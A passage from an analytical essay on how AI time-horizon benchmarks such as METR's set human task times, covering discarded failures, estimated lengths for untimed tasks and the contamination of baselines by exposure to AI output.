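The bonuses Witkin describes gave people another reason to switch tasks, since the hourly rate was the same for every task. Someone who earns $80 an hour might be stuck on a task that takes four hours on average. If three more hours would give them a 10% chance of success, their expected success bonus is $16. If they instead spend those hours on a task that takes three hours on average, with an 80% chance of success, their expected bonus is $96. Kwa and colleagues acknowledged that the scheme also encouraged quick guesses. Wrong guesses are dropped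 from the data with the other failures, so only the lucky ones remain, as unusually fast successes.

METR's case for discarding these failures is strong when people left for a better-paid task, because leaving for that reason is little evidence of how hard the first task was. The case is weaker when people failed because they lacked expertise. David Rein said METR wanted to leave expertise out of the measure, which supports excluding these failures, but the remaining times then describe only the people who turned out to be suited to the task. Kwa and colleagues also noted that some failures, such as those on tasks that require guessing, have causes that affect models too.

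They expected the bias to be largest on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the baseliners succeeded. If those tasks are longer than rated, METR has underestimated the best models and perhaps the speed of progress. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, posted on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts lengthened models' horizons by 28% to 47%. This correction is substantial, but much smaller than the invented example might suggest. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10%.

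### The baseliners' own time horizon

Kwa and colleagues also fitted their equation to the human attempts, as if the baseliners were another AI model. The baseliners' 50% time horizon was only about 1.5 hours. METR had expected about eight hours, because it paid people for up to eight hours per task, and a person with that much time should complete about half of all eight-hour tasks. Taken literally, the result means that skilled professionals fail more than half of three-hour tasks, and that o3, which had a horizon of 110 minutes in the same study, was already ahead of them.

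METR considers the figure artificially low because people had reasons to quit. Discarding failures when setting task lengths lowers it further. If a task takes four hours but METR rates it at 76 minutes, everyone who gives up on it counts as failing a 76-minute task. This doesn't make the comparison with AI unfair, since METR judges the models against the same ratings.

An online essay, *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, argues that AI should nevertheless be compared with the human reliability that METR measured. People also become less reliable as tasks get longer, so a model could outperform them at every length and still have a finite 50% horizon. The fitted human curve gives baseliners a 22% success rate on a 16-hour task and, if extended far beyond the data, about 3% on a month-long one. On this view, there is no reason to require 50% from a "human-level" AI on tasks that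 humans would usually fail.

The essay proposes using the task length at which the human and AI curves cross. If the AI has horizon h₁ and slope β₁ and the humans have h₂ and β₂, the crossing point t* satisfies:

log t* = (β₁ log h₁ − β₂ log h₂) / (β₁ − β₂)

GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes, compared with 98 for the baseliners, and was more reliable than they were on tasks of up to about four and a half hours. The baseliners did better on longer tasks because their success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer. The task length at which the two were equally reliable had been doubling every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period.

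The formula divides by the difference between the two slopes, which were 0.38 per doubling of task length for the baseliners and 0.40 for Claude Opus 4.5. This difference is so small that the crossing point came out at 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The author warned against taking this number seriously. When the author recalculated it for hypothetical baseliners who would succeed on half of 16-hour tasks instead of 22%, the crossing point fell to 35.9 minutes.

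Comparing success rates at a single task length is more informative. With the essay's slopes, the curves imply success rates on a four-hour task of about 53% for Claude Opus 4.5, 38% for METR's baseliners, and 62% for the hypothetical stronger baseliners. The model clearly outperformed the people METR paid, but these data don't show whether it outperformed professionals who had good reason to finish.

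The essay is right that 50% has no special connection with human ability, and that METR should not assume, without saying so, that people can do any task given enough time. But METR's objection to its own human data is also reasonable, because the scheme paid people to behave in a way that lowers the success rate. The size of that effect is unknown, since Kwa and colleagues had only an impression that a substantial share of failures had irrelevant causes. An evaluator could measure it by giving people a single long task, ample time and a large payment for success. Claude Opus 4.5 is no longer a leading model, so the result would now be more useful for understanding the human scale than for deciding whether that model had passed it.

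### Typical, best and combined performance

The fastest successful time on a task depends on how many people try it, which is a problem if an evaluator uses that time as the task's length in order to compare AI with the best available human performance. If times vary as much as METR's did, the fastest of three successful people typically takes about half as long as an average one, and the fastest of ten about 30% as long. Adding people makes the geometric mean more precise but doesn't steadily lower it.

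Kwa and colleagues recalculated their results on tasks with at least two baselines, using first the best time for each task and then the worst. The results largely held up, as one would expect if each change altered all the task lengths by roughly similar factors.

Combining people's efforts can make human performance look better or worse. Pooling the FrontierMath teams' answers raised the human score, but adding up everyone's time, including time spent on failures, makes human work look slower. In the example with five people, the fastest took 30 minutes, while the group spent 370 minutes per success. The 30-minute figure suits a company that already knows who its fastest specialist is, and the 370-minute figure suits one that has to hire strangers.

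### How precise the result is

METR estimates the uncertainty in its horizons by resampling. It draws task families at random from the suite, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, then does the same with the tasks in each family and the AI's attempts at each task. It recalculates the horizon and repeats the process thousands of times. In the original study, this gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

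The intervals for individual models are much wider. In a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, METR said these intervals often extend by a factor of two in both directions, largely because the choice of tasks matters. The original suite had few tasks of some lengths. *How to game the METR plot*, another online essay, counted only 14 between one and four hours long, the range that leading models had reached in 2025. METR added more tasks in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the new estimates mostly fell within the earlier intervals, which is some evidence that those intervals were about the right size.

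A set of tasks that happens to be easy for one model is usually easy for the others too. Errors in the models' horizons therefore tend to go in the same direction, so comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than the horizons themselves. Even so, METR sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

Resampling leaves the human times fixed, as Witkin complained. METR estimated in its March note that 80% of individual successful attempts fall within about a factor of three of the task's true length. If three people's times were independent, 80% of their geometric means would fall within a factor of about 1.8 of the true length. Witkin expected proper confidence intervals for the human times to be enormous, which is a fair description for single tasks.

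But many of these errors cancel out across the whole suite. When ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in human times, the confidence intervals for the models' horizons widened by only 14%. Consistent errors are a bigger problem. If METR's baseliners were all slower or faster than the intended group by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also change if stronger baseliners tended to take the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler could not test whether they did.

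Random errors can also bias the result for the best models. The tasks with the longest ratings include some that aren't especially long but happened to get slow baseliners. A model that succeeds on them gets credit for longer tasks than it really completed. METR's March note tries to correct for this by adding extra noise to the human times, observing how the horizons change, and extrapolating backwards to times with no noise at all. The table shows how this and other changes would affect Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time:

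| Analysis | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 12 hours |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Use private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Correct for noise in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |

In the second row, the model's 50% horizon gets shorter even though its results improve. The standard curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so when a model occasionally fails one, the fitting procedure flattens the whole curve. A flatter curve falls more slowly on long tasks, where there are few data to constrain it, and so crosses 50% later. Removing the easy failures makes the curve steeper, which shortens the 50% horizon but almost doubles the 80% horizon, to over two hours.

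The drop in the third row comes mainly from the RE-Bench tasks, all of which were public. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on them, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR attributed the difference to the model being particularly good at optimisation problems. This shows how much a few long tasks can affect the estimate.

The noise correction is given as an exact figure, but its size is uncertain. When METR added about as much noise as it believed the data already contained, the horizon sometimes stayed the same and sometimes more than doubled. The note's calculations also exclude failed human attempts. ErnestScribbler's analysis suggests that including them would probably lengthen the horizon. Correcting for noise would probably shorten it, but there is no reason to expect the two adjustments to cancel out exactly.

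Most of the alternatives METR tried gave results within the published confidence intervals, but they made more difference as models approached the longest tasks in the suite. By May 2026, METR was warning that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. The update added tasks estimated to take humans much longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

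## Estimating human time when nobody attempts the task

The newest AI agents can do long tasks, but people rarely attempt them under test conditions, so evaluators have to estimate how long a person would take. They can ask experts or a language model for an estimate, or predict the time from how often AI models succeed.

### Why long tasks go untimed

Some tasks have no human attempts mainly because paying people to try them is expensive. One of the METR paper's authors, replying online to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, wrote that METR had already spent over $150,000 on baselining. At the hourly rates Witkin reported, one attempt at an eight-hour task costs $400 to $800 before bonuses. If half of the attempts fail, getting three successful ones costs $2,400 to $4,800. For a task that takes a working month, three successful attempts would cost about $50,000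 to $100,000.

Even benchmarks with much shorter tasks have this problem. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* (2026) timed at least three people on most of its search and coding tasks, but used published estimates for the hardest coding puzzles to save money.

People also drop out, and METR mostly stopped its baseliners at eight hours, so longer tasks could rarely produce a successful time. The HCAST contributor pointed out that a task that takes people 1 to 10 hours would get about the same measured time as one that takes them 1 to 100 hours, because only the quick attempts would count.

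Willing experts may be getting scarcer too. In a study of how AI tools affect productivity, METR (2026) found that more developers were declining to take part because they did not want to work without AI. The study wasn't setting human baselines, but those also require experts who are willing to work unaided.

### METR's estimated tasks

When METR released Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026, it raised the number of tasks rated at eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Five of the 31 had measured human times, down from six of the earlier 14. METR used estimates for the other 26.

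For the original tasks without a successful baseline, Kwa and colleagues based their estimates partly on the length of similar tasks and partly on trial runs, in which someone checks that a task works but doesn't follow the rules for a baseline. The HCAST contributor said that for one task, METR relied mainly on the hours reported by a playtester the contributor had recruited, and paid both of them more if the playtester reported more hours. The contributor trusted the playtester but didn't trust this arrangement. METR's data listed the easy version of the task at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

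Errors like this had little effect on the trend at first. When the contributor removed all the estimated tasks from the original data, the trend hardly changed, possibly because the models of the time failed nearly all of them. If every model fails a task, rating it at 10 hours or 18 makes little difference. But by January 2026, METR was reporting that the newest models could do most of the suite, so the ratings of long tasks now matter more. The contributor had warned that measured times were probably too short and estimated times possibly too long. If so, progress would look faster than it was as models moved from the measured tasks to the estimated ones.

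Time Horizon 1.1 showed faster progress, with a doubling time since 2023 of 131 days instead of 165. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. Errors in the estimated times could also have contributed, and the published comparison can't separate the two effects.

The extra tasks lowered the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times. But the interval still leaves out any error in the human times. This is a particular problem above 16 hours, because a 20-hour horizon would depend on a few very long tasks, and nobody had measured human times for most of them. METR later warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

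### Merging experts' estimates

*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026) is a benchmark of 108 computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim using receipts from several websites. Its designers put the median time for a skilled person at about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the first OSWorld. Two people independently complete each task before it enters the benchmark, which shows that the task is possible and helps the designers check the scoring. To compare agents on short and long tasks, the designers use expected times for a person.

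Experts may find it easier to give a range than a single number. To merge two ranges, an evaluator can take the midpoint of each and then the geometric mean of the midpoints. If one expert expects a task to take one to two hours and another expects two to six, the midpoints are 1.5 and 4 hours and the merged estimate is about 2.4 hours. This reduces the influence of one expert's odd guess, but it doesn't help if both experts make the same mistake. For example, experts who have just checked a task's scoring criteria know what the result should look like, and may both forget how long a new user would take to work that out.

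The OSWorld times seem to put tasks in a sensible order. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks rated under 45 minutes and none of those rated over 163 minutes. But the pattern would look the same if every task took twice as long as estimated, so it provides little evidence about whether the times themselves are accurate.

### The check on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified allows a more direct check, because METR timed people on a few of its tasks. The time bands came from 93 software developers, who reviewed 1,699 candidate tasks for OpenAI. Kwa and colleagues converted each band into a single time by taking the geometric mean of its two ends, so "1 to 4 hours" became two hours. They then had contractors attempt six of the tasks:

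| Annotators' band | Converted estimate | Measured time |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 3.9 minutes | 32.9 minutes on average (8, 26, 67 and 84) |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 30 minutes | not measured |
| 1 to 4 hours | 120 minutes | 131.6 minutes on average |
| Over 4 hours | 480 minutes | not measured |

The easy tasks took more than eight times as long as estimated, and the harder ones took only 10% longer. Some of the gap for the easy tasks comes from converting the time band to a single number, since 3.9 minutes is low for a band that goes up to 15. But three of the four easy tasks took longer than 15 minutes. The check is very small, and it leaves out the 15-minute-to-1-hour band, which contains 52% of the benchmark's tasks.

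The uneven errors made AI progress look faster. Weak models succeed mostly on easy tasks, so their horizons depend on the ratings that were furthest too low. Stronger models' horizons depend more on the harder tasks, where the estimates were closer. Kwa and colleagues compared the horizons of six models on SWE-bench Verified and on METR's own tasks, including these four:

| Model | Horizon on METR's tasks | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified |
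|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| GPT-4 1106 | 8.6 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new) | 29.0 minutes | 16.9 minutes |
| o1 | 39.2 minutes | 51.2 minutes |

From Claude 3 Opus to o1, the horizon grew about sixfold (2.6 doublings) on METR's tasks and about 62-fold (5.9 doublings) on SWE-bench Verified. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of around 70 days on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's tasks. If the time estimates were off by the same factor on every task, the doubling time would not have changed. The two sets of tasks also differ in other ways, and six timed tasks are too few to show how much of the gap comes from the estimates.

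### Estimators who have seen the solution

The SWE-bench annotators read the adopted fix before estimating how long the task would take. This could have made their estimates too low because of hindsight bias, the tendency to see something as more obvious once you know the answer. The effect was perhaps largest for small fixes.

Epoch AI found that the estimates correlated well with the amount of code in the adopted fix, and that fixes rated under 15 minutes changed only about five lines on average. Annotators who judged the work by the length of the fix would be expected to produce this pattern, but annotators who had never seen the fix might have produced a similar correlation, because small fixes are probably quicker on average.

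METR's timings don't settle the question either, because its contractors differed from the engineer the annotators had in mind. That engineer already knew the codebase a little, and OpenAI told annotators to assume that any serious ambiguity in the problem had been cleared up. METR's contractors were new to the code. If they needed an extra half hour to find their way around, a 4-minute job would take 34 minutes and a two-hour job two and a half hours. This is close to what METR found, and hindsight bias isn't needed to explain it.

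To measure the effect of exposure, an evaluator could show the fix to only half of the estimators and compare both groups' estimates with the times of engineers who know the codebase. In METR's 2026 maintainer review, people who knew the codebase estimated how long the work would take them from scratch, which avoids the problem of estimators being unfamiliar with the code. But they gave these estimates on the form for reviewing a finished patch, so there were no estimates from people who hadn't seen one to compare. Exposure could raise estimates as well as lower them, since a bad patch may reveal difficulties that a maintainer would otherwise have missed.

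### Predicting human time from AI results

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, estimated human times without asking anyone to estimate or attempt the new tasks. They collected the passes and failures of many AI models on METR's tasks and four other benchmarks, then fitted this equation:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

P is the probability that a model passes a task, θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a describes how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. σ is the logistic function, as in METR's time-horizon formula. METR measures difficulty by human times, while BRIDGE estimates it from the models' results.

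These difficulty scores have no units, so Liu and colleagues used METR's 170 tasks to convert them into minutes. They plotted the logarithm of METR's human time against the difficulty score b and fitted a straight line. Each extra point multiplied the human time by about 2.26, and the line accounted for 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time. To predict the time for a new task, they found its difficulty from the models' results and read the time off the line. For example, if a task with a difficulty of 0 takes people 30 minutes, one with a difficulty of 2 should take about 153 minutes.

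They tested the method on Cybench, a set of hacking-competition puzzles whose human times they had not used to fit the line. For 92.3% of the tasks, the prediction was between half and twice the recorded time. This is good accuracy for such an inexpensive method, although the predictions explained only 45% of the variation. Cybench's times are also not quite the same measure as METR's, because Cybench uses the time of the first team to solve each puzzle and METR averages the times of people who succeeded.

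Liu and colleagues left out Cybench tasks that no model had solved, because the equation can't reliably estimate their difficulty. The method is therefore least useful for tasks that current AI can't solve, which are often too long for people to attempt.

A deeper problem with using these times to compare AI with people is that BRIDGE will tend to give a long human time to tasks that models often fail, even if people find them easy. It would probably give a long time to the ten-file commenting job, which took a METR maintainer five minutes, because the models almost always failed it. If BRIDGE relied on o1's results alone, it would also rate METR's file search with meaningless file names as quicker than the original search, although the version with meaningless names took people more than twice as long.

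These errors may cancel out in an estimate of the typical time for a large group of tasks. They matter much more for identifying work that is unusually hard or easy for AI compared with people, because the method assumes that tasks harder for AI are also harder for people. A finding that AI fails more often on tasks with longer BRIDGE times would also be largely circular, because the method estimates longer times for tasks that AI fails more often.

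Liu and colleagues used BRIDGE to estimate that AI time horizons double about every six months. They presented this as independent support for METR's trend, but it is only partly independent because BRIDGE uses METR's human times to convert a model's ability score into minutes. If METR's times for long tasks are too high, the line used for this conversion is too steep, and horizons appear to double too quickly in both studies. The agreement does suggest that models were improving at a similar rate on a wider range of tasks.

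### Asking a language model

A language model can estimate how long a task would take a human from the task description alone. Liu and colleagues tried this with Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. On Cybench, both models put the tasks in roughly the right order but consistently overestimated the times. On SWE-bench Verified, their estimates were too close together to separate short tasks from long ones.

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) studied how such estimates depend on the question. Claude Fable 5's time estimates for "a skilled human professional" were about four times its estimates for itself, and GPT-5.6 Sol's were about three times. Changing the phrase to "a human expert" moved the estimates by only about 3%. For rebuilding LuaJIT, a program that runs Lua code, Fable 5's estimates were 480 minutes for itself and 240,000 minutes, or about two years of full-time work, for a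 human.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko did not compare these human estimates with measured human times, so the ratios don't show how much faster AI is. The models' predictions about themselves, which are easier to check, were often wrong. In the main experiment, 83% of GPT-5.6 Sol's forecasts of its own running time were too high, and they were typically off by a factor of 3.8.

Researchers already use such estimates for work that would be impractical to time. Epoch AI used three models to estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would have needed for each of 7,524 code changes to OpenAI's Codex project. The models ranked the changes in a very similar order, but for the median change the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. Like the SWE-bench annotators, the models had seen the finished code.

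Epoch AI adapted the method from METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), which had checked its model's estimates against only 34 known values. According to Epoch AI, these values came from human estimates, and the model was usually within a factor of two to three of them. Epoch AI reported that in the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the main contributors' working days produced more than 24 hours' worth of unaided work. Errors of a factor of two to three can change that result. For example, if one model estimated a day's output at 30 hours and another at 12, only the first estimate would exceed what a person could do in a day without AI.

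## Keeping human attempts independent of AI output

Estimated task times need to be checked against measured times, and a measured time counts as "without AI" only if the person actually worked without it. Results from people who use AI are also worth collecting, but to answer different questions.

### What each kind of attempt measures

Suppose a company wants a report on whether to open a shop in a new town. If an analyst writes it alone, that is an unaided attempt, and comparing it with an AI agent's report helps the company judge whether the agent could replace the analyst. If the analyst works with a chatbot open, the attempt is AI-assisted, and comparing it with unaided attempts gives an idea of what AI adds. The analyst could also correct the agent's finished report. That attempt is AI-assisted too, but its time measures how long it takes to check and repair a report rather than write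 one.

The cost of checking decides whether delegation saves time. Let U be the hours an unaided report takes, C the hours needed to check and correct a draft, and p the probability that a draft is good enough to correct. If the analyst starts again whenever a draft is unusable, the average human time per report is:

C + (1 − p)U

This is less than U whenever C is less than pU. If unaided work takes four hours and checking takes one, delegation saves time when more than a quarter of the drafts are usable. The formula leaves out errors that the analyst misses, which could do harm that far outweighs the hours saved. Checking time also can't be substituted for unaided time in a human baseline. A benchmark that recorded the hour of checking as the human time would rate a four-hour task at one hour, and an agent that completed it would get too little credit.

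*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) used both unaided and AI-assisted reference deliverables for 220 GDPval tasks to estimate how much economic value AI systems produce for the energy they consume. It valued an AI's output by the human work that output could replace. Experts working without AI produced one set of deliverables, and different people produced the other using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 through the ordinary web chat.

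The experts with AI took about 23% less time on average. GLM 5.2, a model from Z.ai, matched or beat their work about half as often as it did the unaided work. Half as many successes, each replacing 23% less human time, would reduce the time the model saves by about 62%. Zeinali and colleagues reported a 65% fall in time saved per unit of energy. The model's work was the same in both comparisons, so the whole fall comes from changing the human reference.

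The unaided reference stayed the primary one because it doesn't depend on a particular assisting model, interface or way of working. If the experts had used a newer Claude, the assisted reference would probably have improved, and GLM 5.2 would have scored worse without changing. The assisted reference is closer to how many professionals now work, so it suits a company whose staff already use AI and which wants to know what full automation would add.

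The two sets of experts may have differed in speed or skill, so the 23% is not a clean measure of how much time AI assistance saves. Zeinali and colleagues also counted the time experts spent waiting for the chatbot, which people at work might spend on something else. A language model judged every comparison. Human experts reviewed 32 of the comparisons between GLM 5.2's work and unaided work, and in 23 they agreed with its judgment on whether GLM 5.2 had at least tied.

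### Why a corrected draft makes a poor reference

A person who corrects an agent's work tends to keep its approach, along with any errors and omissions they don't notice. Suppose the agent overlooks an important cost in 20% of its reports on new shops, and analysts working alone do the same in 20% of theirs, independently of the agent. A grader who can spot a missing cost only by comparing two reports will catch 80% of the agent's omissions, because the analyst's report includes the cost in those cases.

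If the analysts instead correct the agent's drafts and notice half of the omissions, their reports lack a cost only 10% of the time, which makes them more useful to the company than before. But they are less useful for evaluating the agent, because every cost still missing from them is also missing from the agent's version, and the grader now catches only 50% of the agent's omissions.

Adding more people doesn't fix the bias from seeing AI output. If five analysts correct the same AI draft, they may all miss the same mistake, and averaging their results won't remove it. Exposure is also hard to adjust for because it can bias the comparison in either direction. It can make the agent look worse by shortening human times and raising human scores, or better by leading people to repeat the agent's mistakes.

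How much this happens depends on how strongly a draft shapes later work. Researchers have studied this influence mostly in design and translation.

### Examples in design

In experiments published in 1991, Jansson and Smith had engineering students work alone on design problems such as a car-mounted bicycle rack, a measuring cup for blind people and a spill-proof coffee cup. Half of the students also saw a picture of an example solution. According to *Exposure effects in design idea generation*, these students used features of the examples abnormally often on four different problems. They copied flawed features as well as useful ones. Jansson and Smith called this design fixation. According to *Where next for fixation* (2017), they defined it as "a blind adherence to a set of ideas or concepts" that limits a designer's output.

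The groups were small. An anonymous outline of the paper, 导图社区's *Design fixation* (2023), lists 15 students without the example and 16 with it in one experiment, and 13 professional engineers in another. Some later attempts to repeat the effect failed. But the comparison is close to what happens when a baseliner sees an agent's solution first. Both groups produced about the same number of designs, so an evaluator who only counted designs would have missed the effect.

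Examples can also help. Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan (2015), in *Fixation or inspiration*, combined the results of 43 design studies and found that people who saw examples produced ideas that were closer to the examples and fell into fewer categories, but were more novel. This may suit a design firm that needs one original product, but it is a problem for an evaluator who wants to know which solutions people would reach without the agent.

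In *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking*, Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues (2024) asked 60 people with some design experience to sketch as many chatbot avatars as they could in 20 minutes. Everyone first saw an example avatar with 14 distinctive features. Twenty people then worked with no further aid, 20 could search Google Images, and 20 could generate pictures with the AI tool Midjourney. Two raters who didn't know the purpose of the experiment counted how many of the example's features appeared in each sketch.

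According to the study's statistical model, a typical sketch repeated about 24% of the example's features when people had no aid, 33% with image search and 35% with Midjourney. The Midjourney group also produced somewhat fewer and less original sketches than the group with no aid. The two aided groups had similar results, so looking at more pictures probably mattered more than whether an AI had made them. Because all 60 people saw the example, the experiment measures how much AI adds to fixation on something people have already seen. This differs somewhat from the effect of an AI draft on people who haven't seen an example. However, Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues observed that some people moved away from the example but then fixated on Midjourney's pictures.

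### Correcting machine translation

Professional translators often correct machine output, which is called post-editing, so researchers can directly compare correcting a draft with translating from scratch. For *The Efficacy of Human Post-Editing for Language Translation*, Green, Heer and Manning (2013) hired 16 professional translators each for Arabic, French and German. Each person translated 27 English sentences from Wikipedia, some unaided and the others by correcting Google Translate's version. The researchers assigned the sentences at random. They never gave anyone the same sentence twice, because seeing it once would have influenced the second attempt.

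Correcting Google's translations was faster than translating unaided in all three languages. It also produced better translations, which surprised Green and colleagues. They paid online raters to compare every pair of translations of each sentence, and the raters ranked the corrected ones higher in each language. The corrected translations were closer to Google's wording than the unaided ones. Translators could have deleted the suggestion and started afresh, but they typed less and paused for longer, so they were clearly working from it.

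The benefit of correcting machine translation varied from person to person, and six of the 16 German translators were faster unaided. Results also varied across the earlier studies that Green and colleagues reviewed. In a small trial at Adobe, correcting reduced translation time by 22% to 51%. At the company Tilde, translators worked faster but made more errors, and in an experiment from 1989–90, correcting on a computer screen took 20% longer than translating unaided. *DivEMT* (2022), which studied the correction of newer machine translation in several languages, found that the effort required correlated poorly with automatic quality scores, which makes the benefit hard to predict for a new language pair.

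A higher ranking doesn't mean that the draft has left no trace. Toral (2019), in *Post-editese*, compared translations from scratch with corrected ones in three existing datasets. One of the measures was lexical variety, the number of different words in a text divided by its total number of words. The table gives the results relative to human translation from scratch:

| Text and languages | Corrected machine output | Machine output alone |
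|---|---|---|
| News, German to English | −2.1% | −2.9% |
| News, English to German | −1.8% | −3.6% |
| News, Spanish to German | −1.3% | −5.9% |
| Subtitles, English to German | −3.9% | −10.9% |
| Subtitles, English to French | −1.2% | −6.0% |
| News, Chinese to English | −4.8% | −7.0% |

The corrected texts always fell between the other two, although for Spanish to German the difference from human translation was too small to be statistically clear. In the first five rows, the editors restored between about 30% and 80% of the variety that the machine output lacked. This share can't be calculated for Chinese because the editors' drafts came from a different system than the one in the last column. Toral also found that corrected texts followed the source language's order of nouns, verbs and other parts of speech more closely than translations from scratch did.

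Two of the datasets have weaknesses that could explain part of the gap. For the subtitles, volunteers may have done the unaided translations, while professionals corrected the machine output. For the news texts in the first three rows, the human translators had worked from Czech originals and the machines from versions in other languages. The Chinese texts have neither problem and show the largest gap between corrected and unaided work. As Toral acknowledged, less variety isn't necessarily worse, since a technical manual should use the same term every time.

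A trace of machine output that appears in averages over hundreds of sentences may be impossible to see in a single text. Toral describes a study by Daems and colleagues in which neither translation students nor a computer program using 55 features of the text could tell which news translations had started from machine output. An evaluator therefore can't rely on a baseliner's finished work to reveal that they saw a draft, and has to prevent exposure or record it while the person is working.

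### Routes of contamination

An AI's output can reach the human side of a comparison through the baseliner or through the evaluator's own choices:

| Route | Main guard | What the guard can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The baseliner sees the agent's output | Collect the human attempts first, or lock the outputs away | Remarks by staff who have seen the agent's solution |
| The baseliner quietly uses AI | Record the screen, review the recording and remove the attempt | A phone or a second computer |
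| The baseliner finds a solution online | Use private or newly written tasks | Published answers to very similar tasks |
| The evaluator chooses tasks or pass marks after seeing model results | Fix both before running any model | Choices that depend on the human results |

METR recorded people's screens and sound on HCAST so that attempts could be checked by hand, as Kwa and colleagues explain, and removed attempts that involved forbidden AI tools. Recording works better than just telling people not to use AI, partly because they can break the rule by accident, for example when a search engine places an AI-written answer above its results. But removing attempts that involved AI could skew the remaining ones toward people who found the task easy, since people are probably most tempted to ask an AI when they are stuck.

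METR let the human experts use AI tools on RE-Bench, so a model may have to beat AI-assisted scores to count as matching a person. Those scores remain valid as AI-assisted baselines, but they don't show how well the same experts would have done alone.

Public solutions are a particular problem for tasks taken from real projects. A baseliner who searches for the error message from a SWE-bench task may find the fix the developers adopted. METR withholds most of its HCAST tasks from publication, mainly to keep them out of models' training data. This also makes the answers harder for people to find.

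An evaluator's choice of tasks can distort a comparison even if every human attempt is independent. Suppose people and a model each have a 50% chance of correctly answering any question in a set of 200. The evaluator runs the model once and keeps only the 100 or so questions it got wrong. On that set the model's score is zero and the human score is about 50%, although the two are equally good. Running the model again would bring its score back to about 50%. Real models tend to fail the same questions repeatedly, so a second run usually removes only part of the bias. Kwa and colleagues name HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam as tests whose creators filtered the questions against the best models of the time.

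METR took the opposite approach for the very short software tasks it added to HCAST and RE-Bench. Its staff wrote 71 of these tasks before running any model on them, and developed the models' prompt on a separate set. They then dropped five tasks because more than one baseliner had failed each, leaving 66. This is a reasonable way to remove badly written questions, but it also removes some that people may simply find hard. The filtering probably explains a little of the baseliners' 95% success rate on these tasks.

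HCAST's baseliners knew the target score, so METR had to choose it before they started. This gave the pass marks some protection from being adjusted to fit the models' results, because if METR had changed the target later, people and models would no longer have been taking the same test.

### A three-group experiment

Keeping people from seeing the agent's output gives an evaluator a usable baseline but doesn't show what seeing it would have changed. To measure this, the evaluator can randomly assign people to three groups. The no-draft group works unaided. The draft-first group receives the agent's output at the start. The attempt-first group works unaided and submits a locked version, then sees the agent's output and may submit a revised one.

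People who revise get a second look at their work, which might improve it even without a draft. The no-draft group should therefore also submit a version and then spend the same extra time on revision. With invented numbers, the results for a four-hour task might look like this:

| Group and stage | Total hours | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No draft, first version | 4 | 70 |
| No draft, after revising alone | 5 | 74 |
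| Draft first | 1.5 | 76 |
| Attempt first, before seeing the draft | 4 | 70 |
| Attempt first, after seeing the draft | 5 | 82 |

People who start from the draft score 6 points higher than those who start from nothing (76 versus 70) and finish two and a half hours sooner. Green and colleagues measured this contrast in translation. The attempt-first group improves by 12 points after seeing the draft, but the no-draft group improves by 4 just by revising, so the draft itself contributes about 8. People who try the task before seeing the draft score 6 points higher than those who start from it (82 versus 76), but take three and a half hours longer. This difference combines the effects of order and extra time. An evaluator could separate them by giving the draft-first group five hours as well.

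The evaluator should compare the agent's score with the unaided first versions. Two of the three groups produce these, so the experiment yields two sets of baselines. The evaluator should check that the two sets are similar, because people who know they will get help later may not try as hard.

An evaluator can't tell from scores alone whether people copied the draft or reached the same answer independently. The evaluator can measure how similar each person's work is to the draft and use the no-draft group to estimate how much similarity would occur anyway. The evaluator can also plant a few known errors in the draft and count how often they appear in each group's work. If one of these errors appears in 10% of the no-draft group's work and 40% of the draft-first group's, the draft accounts for about 30 of those 40 percentage points.

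An experiment like this needs many people. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, an evaluator needs about 270 attempts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. Having each person do several tasks under different conditions, as Green and colleagues did, reduces the number needed because it cancels out much of the difference between people. But no one can do the same task twice, so the evaluator also needs a good supply of tasks.

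### People who no longer want to work without AI

These comparisons depend on people being willing to do some of the work unaided. METR's studies of experienced open-source developers show how quickly that willingness can shrink. In the first study, with data from February to June 2025, developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). In August 2025, METR started a second study with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. The developers listed tasks from their own projects in advance, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

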